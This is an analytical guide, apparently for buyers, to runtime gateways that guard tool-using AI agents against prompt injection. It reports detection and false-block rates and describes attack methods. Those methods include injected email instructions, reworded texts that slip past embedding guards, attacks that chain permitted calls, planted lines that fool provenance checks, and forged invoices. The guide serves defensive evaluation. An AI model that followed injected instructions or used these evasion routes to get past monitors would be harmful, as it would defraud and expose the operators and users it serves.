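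An attacker who knows which tools the agent has won't ask for ones it lacks. Counting attempts that do makes any gateway's average look better than it is, and Dang reports their share for only one family. If the customer-service share of 42% also applied to indirect injection, the 2.6% success rate there would rise to about 4.5% with those attempts excluded. Buyers should ask for results that exclude them. They should also ask which tools count as absent, because Dang gives `read_db` as an example but elsewhere lists it in the customer-service profile.

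In a separate experiment, Dang spliced exfiltration attacks onto the beginnings of benign sessions to make 1,000 traces, each ending in a sensitive call. Only 14 followed an order of calls that the customer-service profile permitted. When Dang ran those 14 with the actual agent, the guards on text halted all of them.

Fourteen trials are too few to prove much, because the 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate runs from 0% to 23.2%. The guards could be missing almost one attack in four. Bringing the upper limit below 1% would take about 370 attacks in a permitted order without a single success. At a match rate of 1.4%, random splicing would need about 26,000 traces to produce that many, so reading permitted paths from the profile and writing attacks to fit them is more practical.

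Dang also tested better-informed attackers. Those who held 10%, 50% and 90% of the customer-service training traces succeeded in 0.0%, 0.3% and 0.8% of attempts. Another attacker had no traces but could send 100 trial calls and see which ones the gateway allowed. It discovered 88% of the permitted transitions, including those for all the most valuable tools, but only 1.2% of its attacks then succeeded. Dang concludes that the guards provide most of the protection and that keeping the order of calls secret adds little. A halted call leaves the session in the same state, so both honest agents and attackers can try again. Operators could end a session after a few halted calls, though this would cause some more false blocks.

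Dang's explanation for why attacks using stolen traces failed is doubtful. According to the paper, an attacker with most of the traces misjudges the centroid (the average of the recorded texts' embeddings) by more than the guard's radius. But the average of any subset of those texts is no farther from the true centroid than the farthest recorded text is, and the radius is 0.05 larger than that distance. The attacker's estimate therefore falls within the guard's radius. Anyone who holds even one text recorded on a transition also has a text that its guard accepts. The attacks probably failed because harmful text was far in meaning from ordinary text, and that difference protects only against attacks that need unusual text.

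### Reworded text and exact-match lists

When Dang turned off the text guards, the success rate for tool poisoning rose from 3.0% to 18.5%. Yet these guards are also the weakest part of the profile. Dang had a program reword 500 attack texts while keeping their meaning, and 18% of the results passed the guards. Switching to a different embedding model reduced this only to 16.5%. Any guard that tests only closeness in meaning has this weakness.

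Exact matching, which restricts sensitive parameters to values that appear in the corpus, cut the share of reworded texts that got through from 18% to 0.4%. This figure depends on a complete list of sensitive parameters. The list identifies parameters by name, so a file path parameter called `target` would not match the `_path` pattern, and its rate would still be 18%. Dang describes the complete list as a theoretical assumption. A builder can get close to it by having someone review every parameter of every tool and repeat the review whenever a tool changes.

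The provenance system in *Agent-Sentry* treats 21 parameter names as sensitive and keeps exact lists for 16 of them, including recipients, account numbers, passwords and file references. The other five are amounts, one-time passwords, web addresses, message bodies and file contents, which change too often to list. Stolen data would leave the company in a message body, so a gateway that can't restrict the body has to restrict the recipient.

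Other attacks that stay within the profile need no unusual text. Dang compares them to return-oriented programming, in which an attacker does harm by running pieces of the program's own code in a new order. An agent might read a hundred tickets in a row and collect data it would never need for one customer. If the profile contains that loop, each call is normal. Dang recommends limits on repetition and an alarm for unusual volume.

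Testers can search for within-profile attacks without running a model. Tiffany and colleagues evaluated their gateway by assuming that the attacker had complete control of the agent, then checking whether the policy admitted any sequence of calls that reached the attacker's goal. Because a profile is a finite graph, a short program can do the same by listing the permitted routes to each consequential tool and the values their guards accept. A person can then judge what an attacker could do with each route. Dang counted 142 permitted paths in the customer-service profile, of which only 3 ended in `read_db`, so this review is manageable. The test is stricter than a fixed set of attacks because it doesn't depend on what the testers happened to try.

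### When the same value is right in one task and wrong in another

In some cases, no list of acceptable values can separate attacks from legitimate calls. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for prompt injection, includes an office agent with a contact called Lily White. In some tasks, the user asks the agent to email her. In others, the user only wants to delete a calendar event, and an injected instruction tells the agent to send her the attacker's message. A list that includes her address lets the attack through, but one that omits it breaks the legitimate tasks. *Agent-Sentry* reports the effect of this dilemma on Progent, an earlier system with written rules for each tool, which blocked 97.7% of attacks but allowed only 69.2% of benign sessions.

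Checking the order of calls may not help either. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes two sessions of a banking agent that both consist of `read_inbox`, `get_transactions` and `send_money`. In the legitimate session, the agent reads an invoice, finds the supplier among past transactions and pays the account on record. In the attacked session, the account number comes from the text of an email and does not appear in any transaction. Praetor's profile would treat the two sequences of calls identically. An exact list would catch the attacker's account only because it was new, and would also halt the first payment to any genuine new supplier.

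The two sessions differ in provenance, the record of where a value came from. When Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded banking sessions, a rule that flagged every transfer caught 79.2% of the successful attacks but also flagged 44.0% of the benign sessions. They then flagged only transfers to payees missing from earlier account data. This caught 70.0% of the attacks and flagged 24.0% of the benign sessions, though that comparison used only 25 benign sessions.

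*Agent-Sentry* uses provenance in a more elaborate way. It divides tools into those that read data the operator controls, such as a contact list, those that read data outsiders can write, such as incoming email, and those that act. For every parameter of every call it records which earlier tool or user request supplied the value, and whether the agent copied the value, derived it or made it up. It then applies up to three checks to each action:

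1. A trained classifier examines 17 features of the call and its history, such as how many sensitive values came from untrusted sources. It estimates the probability that the call is malicious. Below 0.33 the call runs, from 0.66 upward the system blocks it, and anything in between goes to the next check.
2. A list built from benign sessions settles calls whose sensitive values are both familiar and from a trusted source. All other calls go on to the last check.
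3. A language model compares the call with the user's request. It also receives short excerpts of any untrusted text that supplied a value, marked as data that it must not obey.

In the attack through Lily White, her address reaches the agent in a tool's result, so the classifier is uncertain. The address is on the list but came from an untrusted source, so the second check can't approve it. The language model then finds that the user asked only to delete an event, and blocks the email.

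The system blocked 96.8% of attacks and allowed 96.4% of benign sessions on its developers' own benchmark, which has 2,081 attacks and 3,299 benign sessions across seven agents. The classifier made 96.1% of the decisions by itself, and the language model made only 3.1%. The weakest result was for a shopping agent, with 90.3% of attacks blocked. That agent constantly uses legitimate values from product pages that outsiders can write, so an untrusted source is weaker evidence that a call is malicious.

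The 96.8% is not directly comparable with Praetor's attack success rate because *Agent-Sentry* counts only attacks that had succeeded without a defense, while Dang counts all attempts. By *Agent-Sentry*'s method, Praetor's reduction from 79.0% to 2.2% would be a block rate of about 97.2%. The two systems therefore look similarly effective, though they were tested on different agents and attacks.

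A buyer can reasonably expect less than 96.8% in practice. When the developers trained the system on their own benchmark and tested it on the original tasks of AgentDojo and a similar benchmark, AgentDyn, it blocked 90.9% of attacks and allowed only 64.4% of benign sessions. The paper's abstract reports 94.3% and 95.1% for those tasks, but a buyer should disregard these figures because they come from a version tested on the same sessions it was fitted to.

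The language model alone did almost as well as the whole system on the developers' benchmark, blocking 95.4% of attacks and allowing 98.0% of benign sessions, but its block rate fell to 75.5% with a less carefully written prompt. The main advantages of the first two checks are speed and less reliance on a model that attackers can try to mislead.

All these figures come from replaying recorded sessions, which cannot show how an agent reacts to a refusal. An agent whose call fails tries something else, and sometimes the alternative is what the attacker wanted. Ray ran the same 389 tasks with and without a gate that used a small language model as its judge. The attack succeeded only without the gate in 34 tasks and only with it in 5. With a larger judge model that blocked fewer calls, those counts were 29 and 22, so the gate helped little. Final acceptance tests should therefore use a live agent.

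Provenance also has to be reliable. *Agent-Sentry* gets it from the agent, by adding instructions to the system prompt and fields to the tools' parameters that the model fills in with its sources. This does not meet Dang's requirement that integration work without changes to the agent, and it relies on a model that an injection may already have misled. The system partly compensates by searching the text of earlier untrusted results for the value.

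Kekatos and colleagues found that a single planted line of text defeated their first provenance check in 94% of the banking sessions it would otherwise have flagged, and in 99% of the office sessions. They then changed the check to trust a value only if it came in the response to a lookup that the agent had issued. The same attacks then failed every time, and the revised check caught as many attacks as before with no additional false alarms. An attacker who controls the tool that answers the lookup could still defeat it. A gateway is well placed to apply this check because it can match each response to the call that requested it without asking the agent. It can trace copied values this way, but not values that the agent has rephrased or calculated.

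Another approach is to write a new policy for each task. In the system Tiffany and colleagues built, a language model writes the policy from the user's request and the tools' documentation, without reading outside content. If the user asks to refund whoever sent money last week, the policy requires the agent to list the transactions first, then permits a payment only to a sender and for an amount on that list. If the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the policy permits no payment. Even when the attacker fully controlled the agent, these policies ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks on AgentDojo. On Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks, they ruled out 62% to 85%, about twice as many as lists of permitted tools did. This approach suits general-purpose assistants, whose proper behavior changes with every request.

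None of these methods reliably detects a false document that looks genuine. If a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, and the file is a convincing invoice with the attacker's account number in place of the supplier's, then the request, the order of calls and the source of the value all look normal. *Agent-Sentry* acknowledges that its language model won't reliably block this. For payments to new accounts, the operator needs confirmation from outside the session, such as a call to the supplier on a number already on file.

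## Measure how much legitimate work is blocked

A profile contains only recorded steps. Unrecorded steps can come from an attacker, but also from an agent doing legitimate work when a ticket is empty, a search fails or a customer asks for something unusual. The gateway cannot tell these cases apart and halts them all, so any profile built from examples will cause some false blocks. Their number depends on how much of the agent's legitimate work is rare, which an operator can estimate from the benign corpus before testing.

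### Estimate false blocks from the corpus

The estimate goes back to the wartime codebreaking of I. J. Good and Alan Turing, as Skorski (2021) notes in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*. Applied to a profile, it is

`chance that the next transition is new ≈ transitions seen exactly once / all transitions observed`

This is because an observation removed at random from the corpus is new to the remaining corpus only if its transition occurred exactly once. The share of such observations is therefore the chance that a randomly removed observation would be new to a profile built from the rest.

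The ten traces of the ticket agent contain 34 calls, and each call is one observed transition. Two transitions each occur only once: the step to a second `write_summary` and the step from there to `send_email`, so the estimate is 2/34, or 5.9%.

That figure is too low for Praetor, which also halts recorded transitions that pruning has removed. With a minimum count of three, removing one observation causes a false block whenever its transition occurs three times or fewer, because at most two examples then remain. If f1, f2 and f3 are the numbers of transitions seen once, twice and three times, and n is the number of observations, the estimate becomes

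`(f1 + 2 × f2 + 3 × f3) / n`

For the ten traces, this gives (2 + 0 + 9)/34, or 32%. Ten traces are obviously too few, but the formula also works for a corpus of 500, where the shortage is harder to see.

The formula assumes that observations are independent, but calls within a session are not. One decision to rewrite a summary produced both of the transitions that occur once. A better method treats each session as one observation. It leaves out each trace in turn, builds a profile from the others, and checks whether that profile would halt the omitted trace. In the example, the profiles would halt four of the ten traces: the session with the rewritten summary and the three that read a second ticket. Praetor's profiler would take less than two hours to do this for 500 traces. The method also tests the parameter guards, which a count of transitions ignores.

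The guards can block many legitimate calls when there are few examples. Suppose a transition has m recorded values of a quantity that rarely repeats, such as a refund amount. If the next value comes from the same source, it is equally likely to hold any rank among all m + 1 values, so the chance that it falls outside the recorded range is 2/(m + 1). That is 50% with three examples and about 10% with 19. The 5% slack reduces these chances.

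An estimate of zero does not prove that the profile is complete. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) warns that it may be unwise to assume that unseen kinds have no probability, and notes that no estimator of that probability is reliable for every distribution. If the operator prepares a corpus by running each scripted session ten times, almost every transition occurs at least ten times and the estimate falls to nearly zero, although the scripts may omit half of what customers do. Repeated runs of one script should therefore count as a single observation.

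To estimate how much a larger corpus would help, an operator can use a related formula, the Good–Toulmin estimator, which predicts how many new kinds will appear in further samples. According to *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026), it performs well until the sample has doubled and can become unstable beyond that. An operator with 500 traces can therefore reasonably predict how many new kinds the next 500 will add, but not how many the next 4,500 will.

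### Count failed tasks as well as halted calls

A false-block rate that looks small per call can be large per task. Suppose the gateway falsely blocks 0.5% of the calls an agent needs, a task needs 20 calls, and no retry succeeds. The task is completed only if all 20 calls pass, so the share of tasks that fail is

`1 − (1 − 0.005)^20 = 9.5%`

To keep task failures at 2%, the rate per call would have to be about 0.1%. A supplier who reports only the rate per call should therefore also say how many calls a typical task needs.

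False blocks often cluster in the same few tasks, but this calculation treats them as independent. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) measured false-flag rates per result and per task for small classifiers that screen the results of tool calls for injected text. The 97 tasks in AgentDojo produced 339 harmless results, or about 3.5 per task. One classifier flagged 3.5% of the results and at least one result in 12.4% of the tasks, close to the share expected if errors were independent. Another, PIGuard, flagged 29.5% of the results and at least one in 59.8% of the tasks, compared with about 70% expected. On a second benchmark, the first classifier flagged 5.1% of the results and at least one in 6.8% of the tasks, compared with 11% expected. Converting a per-call rate to a per-task rate is useful for planning, but a buyer should ask for a measured rate per task.

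### What Praetor's two failures show

In the test that gave Praetor a BTFR of 2.0%, the gateway halted 12 legitimate calls, and two tasks failed. About two-thirds of those calls belonged to rare sequences, and the rest had parameter values slightly outside what the guards allowed.

Agents may have recovered from most of the halts, because an agent can retry after a halted call. But the 12 halted calls may instead all belong to the two failed tasks. When a tester replays a recording, one halt can lead to others, because the session stays where it was while the recording continues as if the call had run, so later calls also fail to match. Dang doesn't report whether a live agent had the chance to retry, or how many tasks contained a halted call. A buyer should ask for that number, which is between 2 and 12.

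The sample is also small. With 2 failures in 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval is 0.2% to 7.0%, so the true rate could be anywhere from one task in 500 to one in 14. The BTFR was higher under other test conditions. It rose to at most 4.2% when Dang reworded text in 10% to 50% of the test traces, and it reached 7.1% with a context width of five and 24.0% after a change of tools.

With 5,000 traces instead of 500, the BTFR fell to 0.2%, and the attack success rate was 2.6%. A drop in the BTFR is expected because more examples leave fewer transitions unseen or too rare to keep. The size of the improvement is less certain because Dang doesn't state how many tasks were in the larger test. There must have been more than the original 100, since one failure in 100 is already 1%. If there was one failure in 500, the interval would extend to 1.1% and overlap with the earlier one. Recording ten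 times as many traces is still sensible, but an operator should measure the result rather than assume a tenfold reduction in failures.

### Most halted tasks may be legitimate

The operator also needs to know how many halted tasks are attacks, since someone has to review the halted tasks. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate limits the performance of intrusion detection systems because intrusions are rare. Axelsson gave the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A person who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

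When attacks are rare, a gateway can halt far more legitimate tasks than attacked ones, even if its false-halt rate is low. Suppose one task in 10,000 contains an attack, and the gateway halts 97.8% of attacked tasks and 2% of the others. These two halt rates are roughly Praetor's, assuming that every failed attack was halted and every falsely halted task failed. In a million tasks, the gateway halts about 98 of the 100 that contain attacks and about 19,998 legitimate ones, so only about one in 205 halted tasks contains an attack.

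Better detection would hardly change this. If the gateway caught every attack, the ratio would still be one in 201. The false-halt rate and the frequency of attacks matter much more:

| Tasks that contain an attack | Share of halted tasks that are attacks, with 2% false halts | The same share, with 0.2% false halts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 4.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.7% | 33% |
| 1 in 50 | 50% | 91% |

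At the lowest attack rate, the gateway could halt only about one in 10,000 legitimate tasks if half of the tasks it halts are to be attacks. No published result for Praetor is close to that rate.

A gateway still has an advantage over a system that only raises alarms, because it stops the attack even if nobody reads the alert. The risk comes when people review halted calls and decide which to permit in future, because a reviewer who has approved 200 harmless calls in a row may well approve the next one even if it is harmful. Grouping halts with the same missing transition would reduce the number of decisions, but the reviewer must still check the parameter values, since an attack can use the same transition as a legitimate call.

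### Results on one benchmark may not carry over

*Agent-Sentry* shows how much the false-block rate can change between test sets. The system allowed 96.4% of benign sessions on its developers' own benchmark, but 64.4% on the original AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks. A version with handwritten detectors in place of the learned classifier allowed 89.3% and 79.1%, so it blocked more legitimate work than the classifier version on the developers' benchmark but less on the original tasks.

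*Agent-Sentry* gives two reasons for the drop. The first is that users phrase their requests differently in the two benchmarks. Most requests in the developers' benchmark name at least one sensitive value, such as the account to pay. A typical AgentDojo request asks the agent to read a file and pay the bill in it, so every value comes from a source that outsiders can write to. This looks like an injection to a classifier trained on requests that name a sensitive value. The second reason is that the original tasks contain tool sequences that were not in the training sessions.

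The share of benign sessions allowed also varied by agent, from 83.3% for the travel agent to 45.5% for the shopping agent. The shopping figure is based on 11 benign sessions, of which the system allowed 5, so the 95% interval runs from about 17% to 77%. The whole test had only 126 benign sessions. Performance almost certainly fell, but the figures for single agents are too uncertain to use in a purchasing decision.

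When the developers fitted the handwritten version to part of the original tasks and tested it on the rest, it allowed 87.1% of benign sessions, up from 79.1%. The learned version improved only to 69.1%, because it had too few local examples. An operator with little data should therefore compare a simple set of rules with the learned classifier before choosing.

A detector's false alarm rate on everyday text is an even worse guide to its rate on an agent's data. One detector that Liu tested flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of the harmless tool results in AgentDojo and 66.9% of those in the other agent benchmark. PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a message that only confirmed a password update. However, detectors that raised many false alarms on one agent benchmark tended to do so on the other, so results on one set of agent data carry over to another to some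 extent. Liu recommends measuring false alarms on the agent's own tool results and working out how many tasks they would block.

### An audit of eleven evaluations

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, October 2026) reviews the evaluations of eleven systems of this general kind, including Praetor and *Agent-Sentry*. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test sets that mixed benign and attacked sessions. None of the evaluations varied that share, and six did not test on data from a second source. Only Praetor's evaluation tested against attackers who adapt to the defense.

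The audit classes Praetor's evaluation as a partial test across sources because its benign traces came from one benchmark, ToolBench, and its attacks from another, Agent Security Bench. If calls in the two benchmarks differ in style, a profile built from ToolBench may halt the attacks partly because of that difference. Real attacks may not differ in this way, since they arrive through the same agent, tools and data as legitimate work.

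In their own experiments, Abbasi and colleagues trained several simple detectors on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic sessions in five fields such as email and banking. They also used recorded AgentDojo sessions, 2,294 compromised and 392 benign. For the trained detectors, they set alarm thresholds on training data, as an operator would have to. They did not test Praetor or *Agent-Sentry*, so their numbers do not apply directly to either. All the detectors examined finished sessions, whereas a gateway has to decide before each call.

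When attacks are rare, most of a detector's alerts can be false. One detector combined counts of each tool's use with general features such as session length. It had an AUROC of 0.879, where 0.5 is chance. At its threshold, it caught 77.1% of attacks and flagged 19.2% of sessions without attacks. If 2% of sessions contained attacks, 7.6% of its alerts would be correct.

The results also depended on the mix of legitimate sessions. AgentDrift includes some that are hard to distinguish from attacks. If these were the only legitimate sessions in the test, 3.9% of alerts would be correct, compared with 11.7% if it had only ordinary ones. A supplier can therefore make a false-block rate look three times better by testing on easy work. An acceptance test should include the unusual but legitimate cases that the operator's staff already know about, such as a customer who asks for two refunds or wants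 a reply at a different address.

To simulate unseen tools, the researchers hid the names of a growing share of tools from the trained detectors. With all names hidden, the combined detector flagged 65.7% of legitimate sessions, up from 19.2%, and a neural network that read the sequence of tools flagged 73.7%, up from 4.5%. A detector that ignored tool names was unaffected, and it outperformed the combined detector once about half of the calls used unfamiliar tools.

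Most of the damage occurred because the network had an input for "unknown tool" but no training session contained one, so its response to that input was arbitrary. When the researchers replaced 20% of tool names with "unknown" during training, the false alarm rate stayed between 5.3% and 7.0% however many names they hid.

That remedy does not help a profile like Praetor's, which halts every call to an unrecorded tool by design. But the operator can calculate in advance the minimum share of legitimate calls that will be halted. If 3% of legitimate calls use a tool missing from the corpus, the gateway will halt at least that 3%. Abbasi and colleagues recommend that every evaluation report the share of test calls whose tools appear in the training data, and a buyer should ask for this figure.

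**Transfer between benchmarks.** None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo, with AUROCs from 0.473 to 0.520. A detector that used only word frequencies reached 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so the task was learnable, but that detector had mostly learned wording specific to the benchmark. Five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of compromised AgentDojo sessions and in no benign ones. In AgentDrift, the word most strongly associated with harmless sessions was "2026".

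Meta's AlignmentCheck, which had not been trained on either set, did transfer. It asks a language model whether the agent's latest action serves the user's request. On AgentDojo, it reached an AUROC of 0.930 with an open Llama model and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Its false alarm rate was much less stable. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 3.8% of harmless AgentDojo sessions but 31.3% of harmless AgentDrift sessions, including the difficult ones. The same software and settings could therefore be tolerable for one operator and unusable for another.

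The experiment tested transfer between only one pair of benchmarks, in one direction, and the two differ in so many ways that the researchers could not tell which difference caused the failure. The result is less worrying for Praetor than for a classifier trained elsewhere, because an operator builds Praetor's profile from the agent it will protect. But a profile recorded in staging still has to transfer to live traffic, and only a test on live traffic can show how well it does.

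### Replayed traces and live agents

Most of these figures come from replayed recordings. *Agent-Sentry* points out that a language model behaves differently from run to run, so replay makes it possible to compare several versions of the system on identical sessions. Replay is also cheap and cannot send a real email.

But Ray proved that operators cannot, in general, use recordings made without a gate to predict how one will perform. The proof uses two agents that behave identically without a gate, so their recordings are the same. If a gate blocks the first step, one agent stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. An operator cannot determine from the recordings which of the two agents they have.

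Replay can understate or overstate how much legitimate work a gate blocks. It overstates the amount if the agent would have found another permitted way to reach the same result. Ray ran an agent on 949 tasks without a gate and on the same number with each of two gates. Without a gate, the agent completed 25.4% of the tasks. One gate blocked 12% of calls, and the agent completed 24.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The other blocked 78% of calls, and the agent still completed 18.0%. If every blocked call had made its task fail, that last figure would have been close to zero. However, the agent was weak even without a gate, and a gate might have reduced a better agent's completion rate more.

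Replay understates the harm when a block leaves work half done. Suppose the ticket agent issues a refund and the gateway then halts the confirmation email. The agent may start again and issue a second refund, or tell the customer that the request failed. A replay would record only the halted call, not the duplicate refund or false message that the operator would have to correct. Live tests should therefore check the final state of the accounts and mailboxes as well as whether the agent reported success.

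### A procedure for measuring false blocks

The following procedure starts with the cheapest tests and ends with live traffic.

1. **Estimate from the corpus.** Leave out each trace in turn and count the sessions that the resulting profile would halt. If the rate is already too high, record more sessions before doing anything else.

2. **Hold out whole tasks.** If one wording of a request is in the training set and another is in the test set, the test is too easy. Zavrak's metadata-only classifiers, which scored an AUROC of about 0.64 on new tasks, reached 0.898 when sessions were divided at random. The held-out set should include unusual legitimate cases, and the results should state their share.

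3. **Run the live agent with and without the gateway.** Use a staging environment with test accounts, give both versions the same tasks, and repeat each task several times. Agents fail some tasks without any interference, so the useful comparison is between tasks that fail only with the gateway and tasks that fail only without it. The agent should receive the same error message that it will get in production, since its reaction may depend on the wording.

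4. **Report three rates with intervals.** These are the share of legitimate calls halted, the share of tasks with at least one halt, and the BTFR. As with attack tests, an upper limit below 1% takes about 370 tasks without a failure. If the true rate is near 2%, an estimate accurate to within one percentage point takes about 750 tasks. Repeated runs of one task are not independent, so the calculation should treat them as a group.

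5. **Log live traffic without blocking.** The gateway evaluates every call and records its decision, but lets the call run. After a call that the profile would have halted, the gateway should work out the new state from the latest tool names, or it will lose its place. Even then, one odd call remains part of the stored history for a while. With a context width of three, it can cause up to five recorded halts, so the log should count affected sessions separately from calls.

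The logging period should cover the agent's normal cycle of work, including month-end or seasonal tasks, and be long enough to estimate precisely how often the gateway would interrupt legitimate sessions. If 30 of 10,000 legitimate sessions contain a call that the gateway would have halted, the rate is 0.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 0.4%. An operator who can tolerate wrongly halted calls in 0.5% of sessions could turn on blocking. A person has to review the logged calls before blocking starts, because some may be attacks, and the agent needs other protection while the gateway is only logging.

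Logging can't show how the agent reacts to a refusal. The operator should therefore start by blocking in a small share of live sessions, with staff available to finish any task that fails, and extend blocking to the rest once the measured BTFR is acceptable.

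## Keep the delay per call small and bounded

Dang requires the gateway's delay per call to stay below a fixed limit, regardless of how many states the profile has, how long the session has run or how many tools the agent can use. The gateway must also decide on each call without querying an outside service, because it can't control how long that service takes to answer.

### Why a table lookup takes constant time

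When a call arrives, Praetor looks up the session's current state and the tool name in a hash table, which computes an entry's location from its key instead of searching for it. The lookup takes about the same time whether the table has 10 entries or 10,000.

Praetor stores a pointer to the current state, so long sessions don't slow it down either. It needs one lookup per call, or 160 for a session of 160 calls. A gateway that replayed the session from the beginning at each call would need 160 lookups for the last call alone and 12,880 in total.

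Guards on numbers and fixed lists are just as quick. A range takes two comparisons, and a list takes another hash lookup. The tool's definition normally limits the number of parameters, and therefore the number of guards, but a parameter that accepts lists or nested objects can hold any number of values. Aegis, by Yuan and colleagues, reads at most 32 levels of nesting and 10,000 pieces of text, and treats any call that exceeds those limits as suspicious. A gateway with a profile needs similar limits and should halt calls that exceed them.

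### Text checks need a length limit

The claim of constant time is weaker for text. Dang argues that a text check takes a fixed time because every embedding has 384 numbers, but this applies only to comparing the embedding with the centroid. The gateway must first run a neural network on the text to get the embedding, and doubling the length of the text at least doubles that work. The time has an upper limit only if the software cuts the text at a set length.

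This limit is easy to get wrong. In *Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512*, a post about Praetor's embedding model, luciancap001 pointed out that the documentation gives a limit of 256 word pieces (words or parts of words), while the text splitter allowed 512. Praetor's profiler and gateway load the model through different software. If one used 256 and the other 512, the same long email would get two different embeddings. Builders should set the limit explicitly in both programs.

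A gateway that truncates a long text leaves the rest unchecked. It is safer to split the text into pieces, check each one, and halt any call with more than a set number of pieces. The profiler would have to split the recorded texts the same way. At 1.6 ms per piece, checking eight pieces would add about 13 ms.

### Measured delays, throughput and memory

Dang timed 10,000 consecutive calls for agents with 10, 100 and 500 tools. Praetor's median delays were 2.2, 2.6 and 2.3 ms, and 95% of calls were delayed by at most 3.1, 3.8 and 4.2 ms. The 95% limit was about a third higher with 500 tools than with 10, but an extra millisecond is unimportant in practice.

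When a call contains text, the embedding takes about 1.6 ms. That leaves roughly 0.6 ms of the 2.2 ms median for receiving the call, looking up the transition and checking the other guards. The median covers calls with and without text, so a buyer whose agent mostly writes emails should ask for separate figures.

To test throughput, Dang generated artificial profiles with 10 to 10,000 states and sent many calls at once. The gateway handled about 12,500 calls per second at every size, varying by at most 1.5%. This is good evidence that profile size doesn't affect throughput, but the gateway probably couldn't reach that rate for calls that contain text. The test machine had 16 virtual processors, so if each embedding occupies one of them for 1.6 ms, the machine can compute at most 10,000 embeddings per second unless it processes texts in batches. Dang doesn't report delays under heavy load,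 so a buyer should measure them at the expected peak.

The gateway used 41 MB of memory for a customer-service agent with 15 tools. The embedding model took up about 23 MB and the profile less than 1 MB. Most of the rest was general server software. The gateway started in 45 ms, so a restart interrupts the agent only briefly.

Aegis is slower than Praetor but still fast. In their own test of 1,000 calls, Yuan and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 ms, a 95th percentile of 14.7 ms and a 99th percentile of 23.1 ms. Dang measured a median of 8.2 ms with 10 tools and 65.0 ms with 500. Part of the difference from Praetor may come from the connection, since the agent reached Aegis through web requests and Praetor through a faster local connection. The attack results favor running both gateways, which should add a total of about 10 ms per call with 10 tools and 67 ms with 500.

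### A small average can hide long waits

Sending uncertain calls to a language model takes far longer. The judge in *Agent-Sentry* needs an average of 1.2 seconds per call on two large graphics processors. It reviews 3.1% of action calls, while the two earlier checks together take less than 10 ms per session. The judge's average cost per action call is

`0.031 × 1.2 s = 0.037 s`

or 37 ms. But no call waits 37 ms. About 97 calls in 100 wait a few milliseconds, and the other three wait more than a second. Neither the median nor the 95th percentile would reveal the slow calls, because they make up less than 5% of the total. A buyer should therefore ask for the 99th percentile and the longest delay as well.

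The share of tasks that include a slow call can be large:

| Version of *Agent-Sentry* | Action calls sent to the judge | Average delay from the judge | Tasks with at least one such call, out of those with 20 action calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned classifier, all agents | 3.1% | 37 ms | 47% |
| Learned classifier, shopping agent | 15.0% | 180 ms | 96% |
| Handwritten detectors, all agents | 31.0% | 372 ms | 99.9% |

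The last column assumes that uncertain calls are independent. Sessions in the developers' benchmark averaged only two action calls, so about 6% of them would include a wait for the judge.

The 1.2 seconds is an average, and a busy model server can take much longer. To bound the delay, the gateway must limit the judge's time and halt the tool call when that time runs out, so a slow judge will block some legitimate calls. The judge's input needs a limit too. *Agent-Sentry* gives the judge only a short window of earlier calls and short excerpts of outside text, so its work does not grow with the length of the session.

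*NOMOS* (2026) shows how much delay a less restricted judge can add. Its gateway applies rules compiled from a company's written policies and averages 3 microseconds per decision. On simulated airline service tasks, runs with this gateway averaged 21.3 seconds. When a language model instead read the conversation before every call that would change data, runs took 37.1 seconds, and the 95th percentile was 2.8 times as long. The model made about 1.4 decisions per run, so each one added roughly 11 seconds. Some of that time may have been spent on extra turns by the agent, since the model refused half the calls it reviewed.

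Smaller models can reduce the wait. *System1-Arena* (2026) tested local models built for quick decisions, which answered in 41 to 228 ms. But on agent tasks, models of this type chose the correct next step 1.2 to 19.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary language models they were compared with. The test did not measure whether they could recognize attacks, so a builder would have to test that separately.

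A gateway can also do the language model's work in advance. The system in *VIGIL* (2026) uses one model call to translate an agent's written instructions into formal rules, then checks the agent's actions against them. The translation accounts for 92.5% of the 4.38 seconds that the system adds per session, but operators can store the rules and reuse them. The check takes 0.27 seconds. Defenses that use extra models to plan each task are slower. Sessions with one of them, CaMeL, average 26.6 seconds.

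### When milliseconds matter

For most agents, a few milliseconds make no noticeable difference because the model takes seconds to produce each call. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 took a median of 4.6 seconds per step, and four open models took 2.4 to 4.5 seconds. Praetor's 2.2 ms is about 0.05% of 4.6 seconds, Aegis's 65 ms is 1.4%, and a 1.2-second judge is 26%. Tools also take time to run, so the gateway's share of the total is smaller than these figures.

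The comparison is similar over a long task. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents, Claude Opus 5.5 took a median of 160 steps and 80 minutes per run. Assuming one tool call per step, the checks would add roughly the following:

| Check | Delay over 160 calls | Share of 80 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Praetor, 2.2 ms per call | 0.35 seconds | 0.007% |
| Judge on 3.1% of calls, 1.2 seconds each | 6 seconds | 0.1% |
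| Aegis with 500 tools, 65 ms per call | 10 seconds | 0.2% |
| Judge on every call, 1.2 seconds each | 192 seconds | 4% |

Even running a judge on every call may be acceptable for an unattended coding task, but it is harder to accept in a live chat, where the delay keeps the customer waiting.

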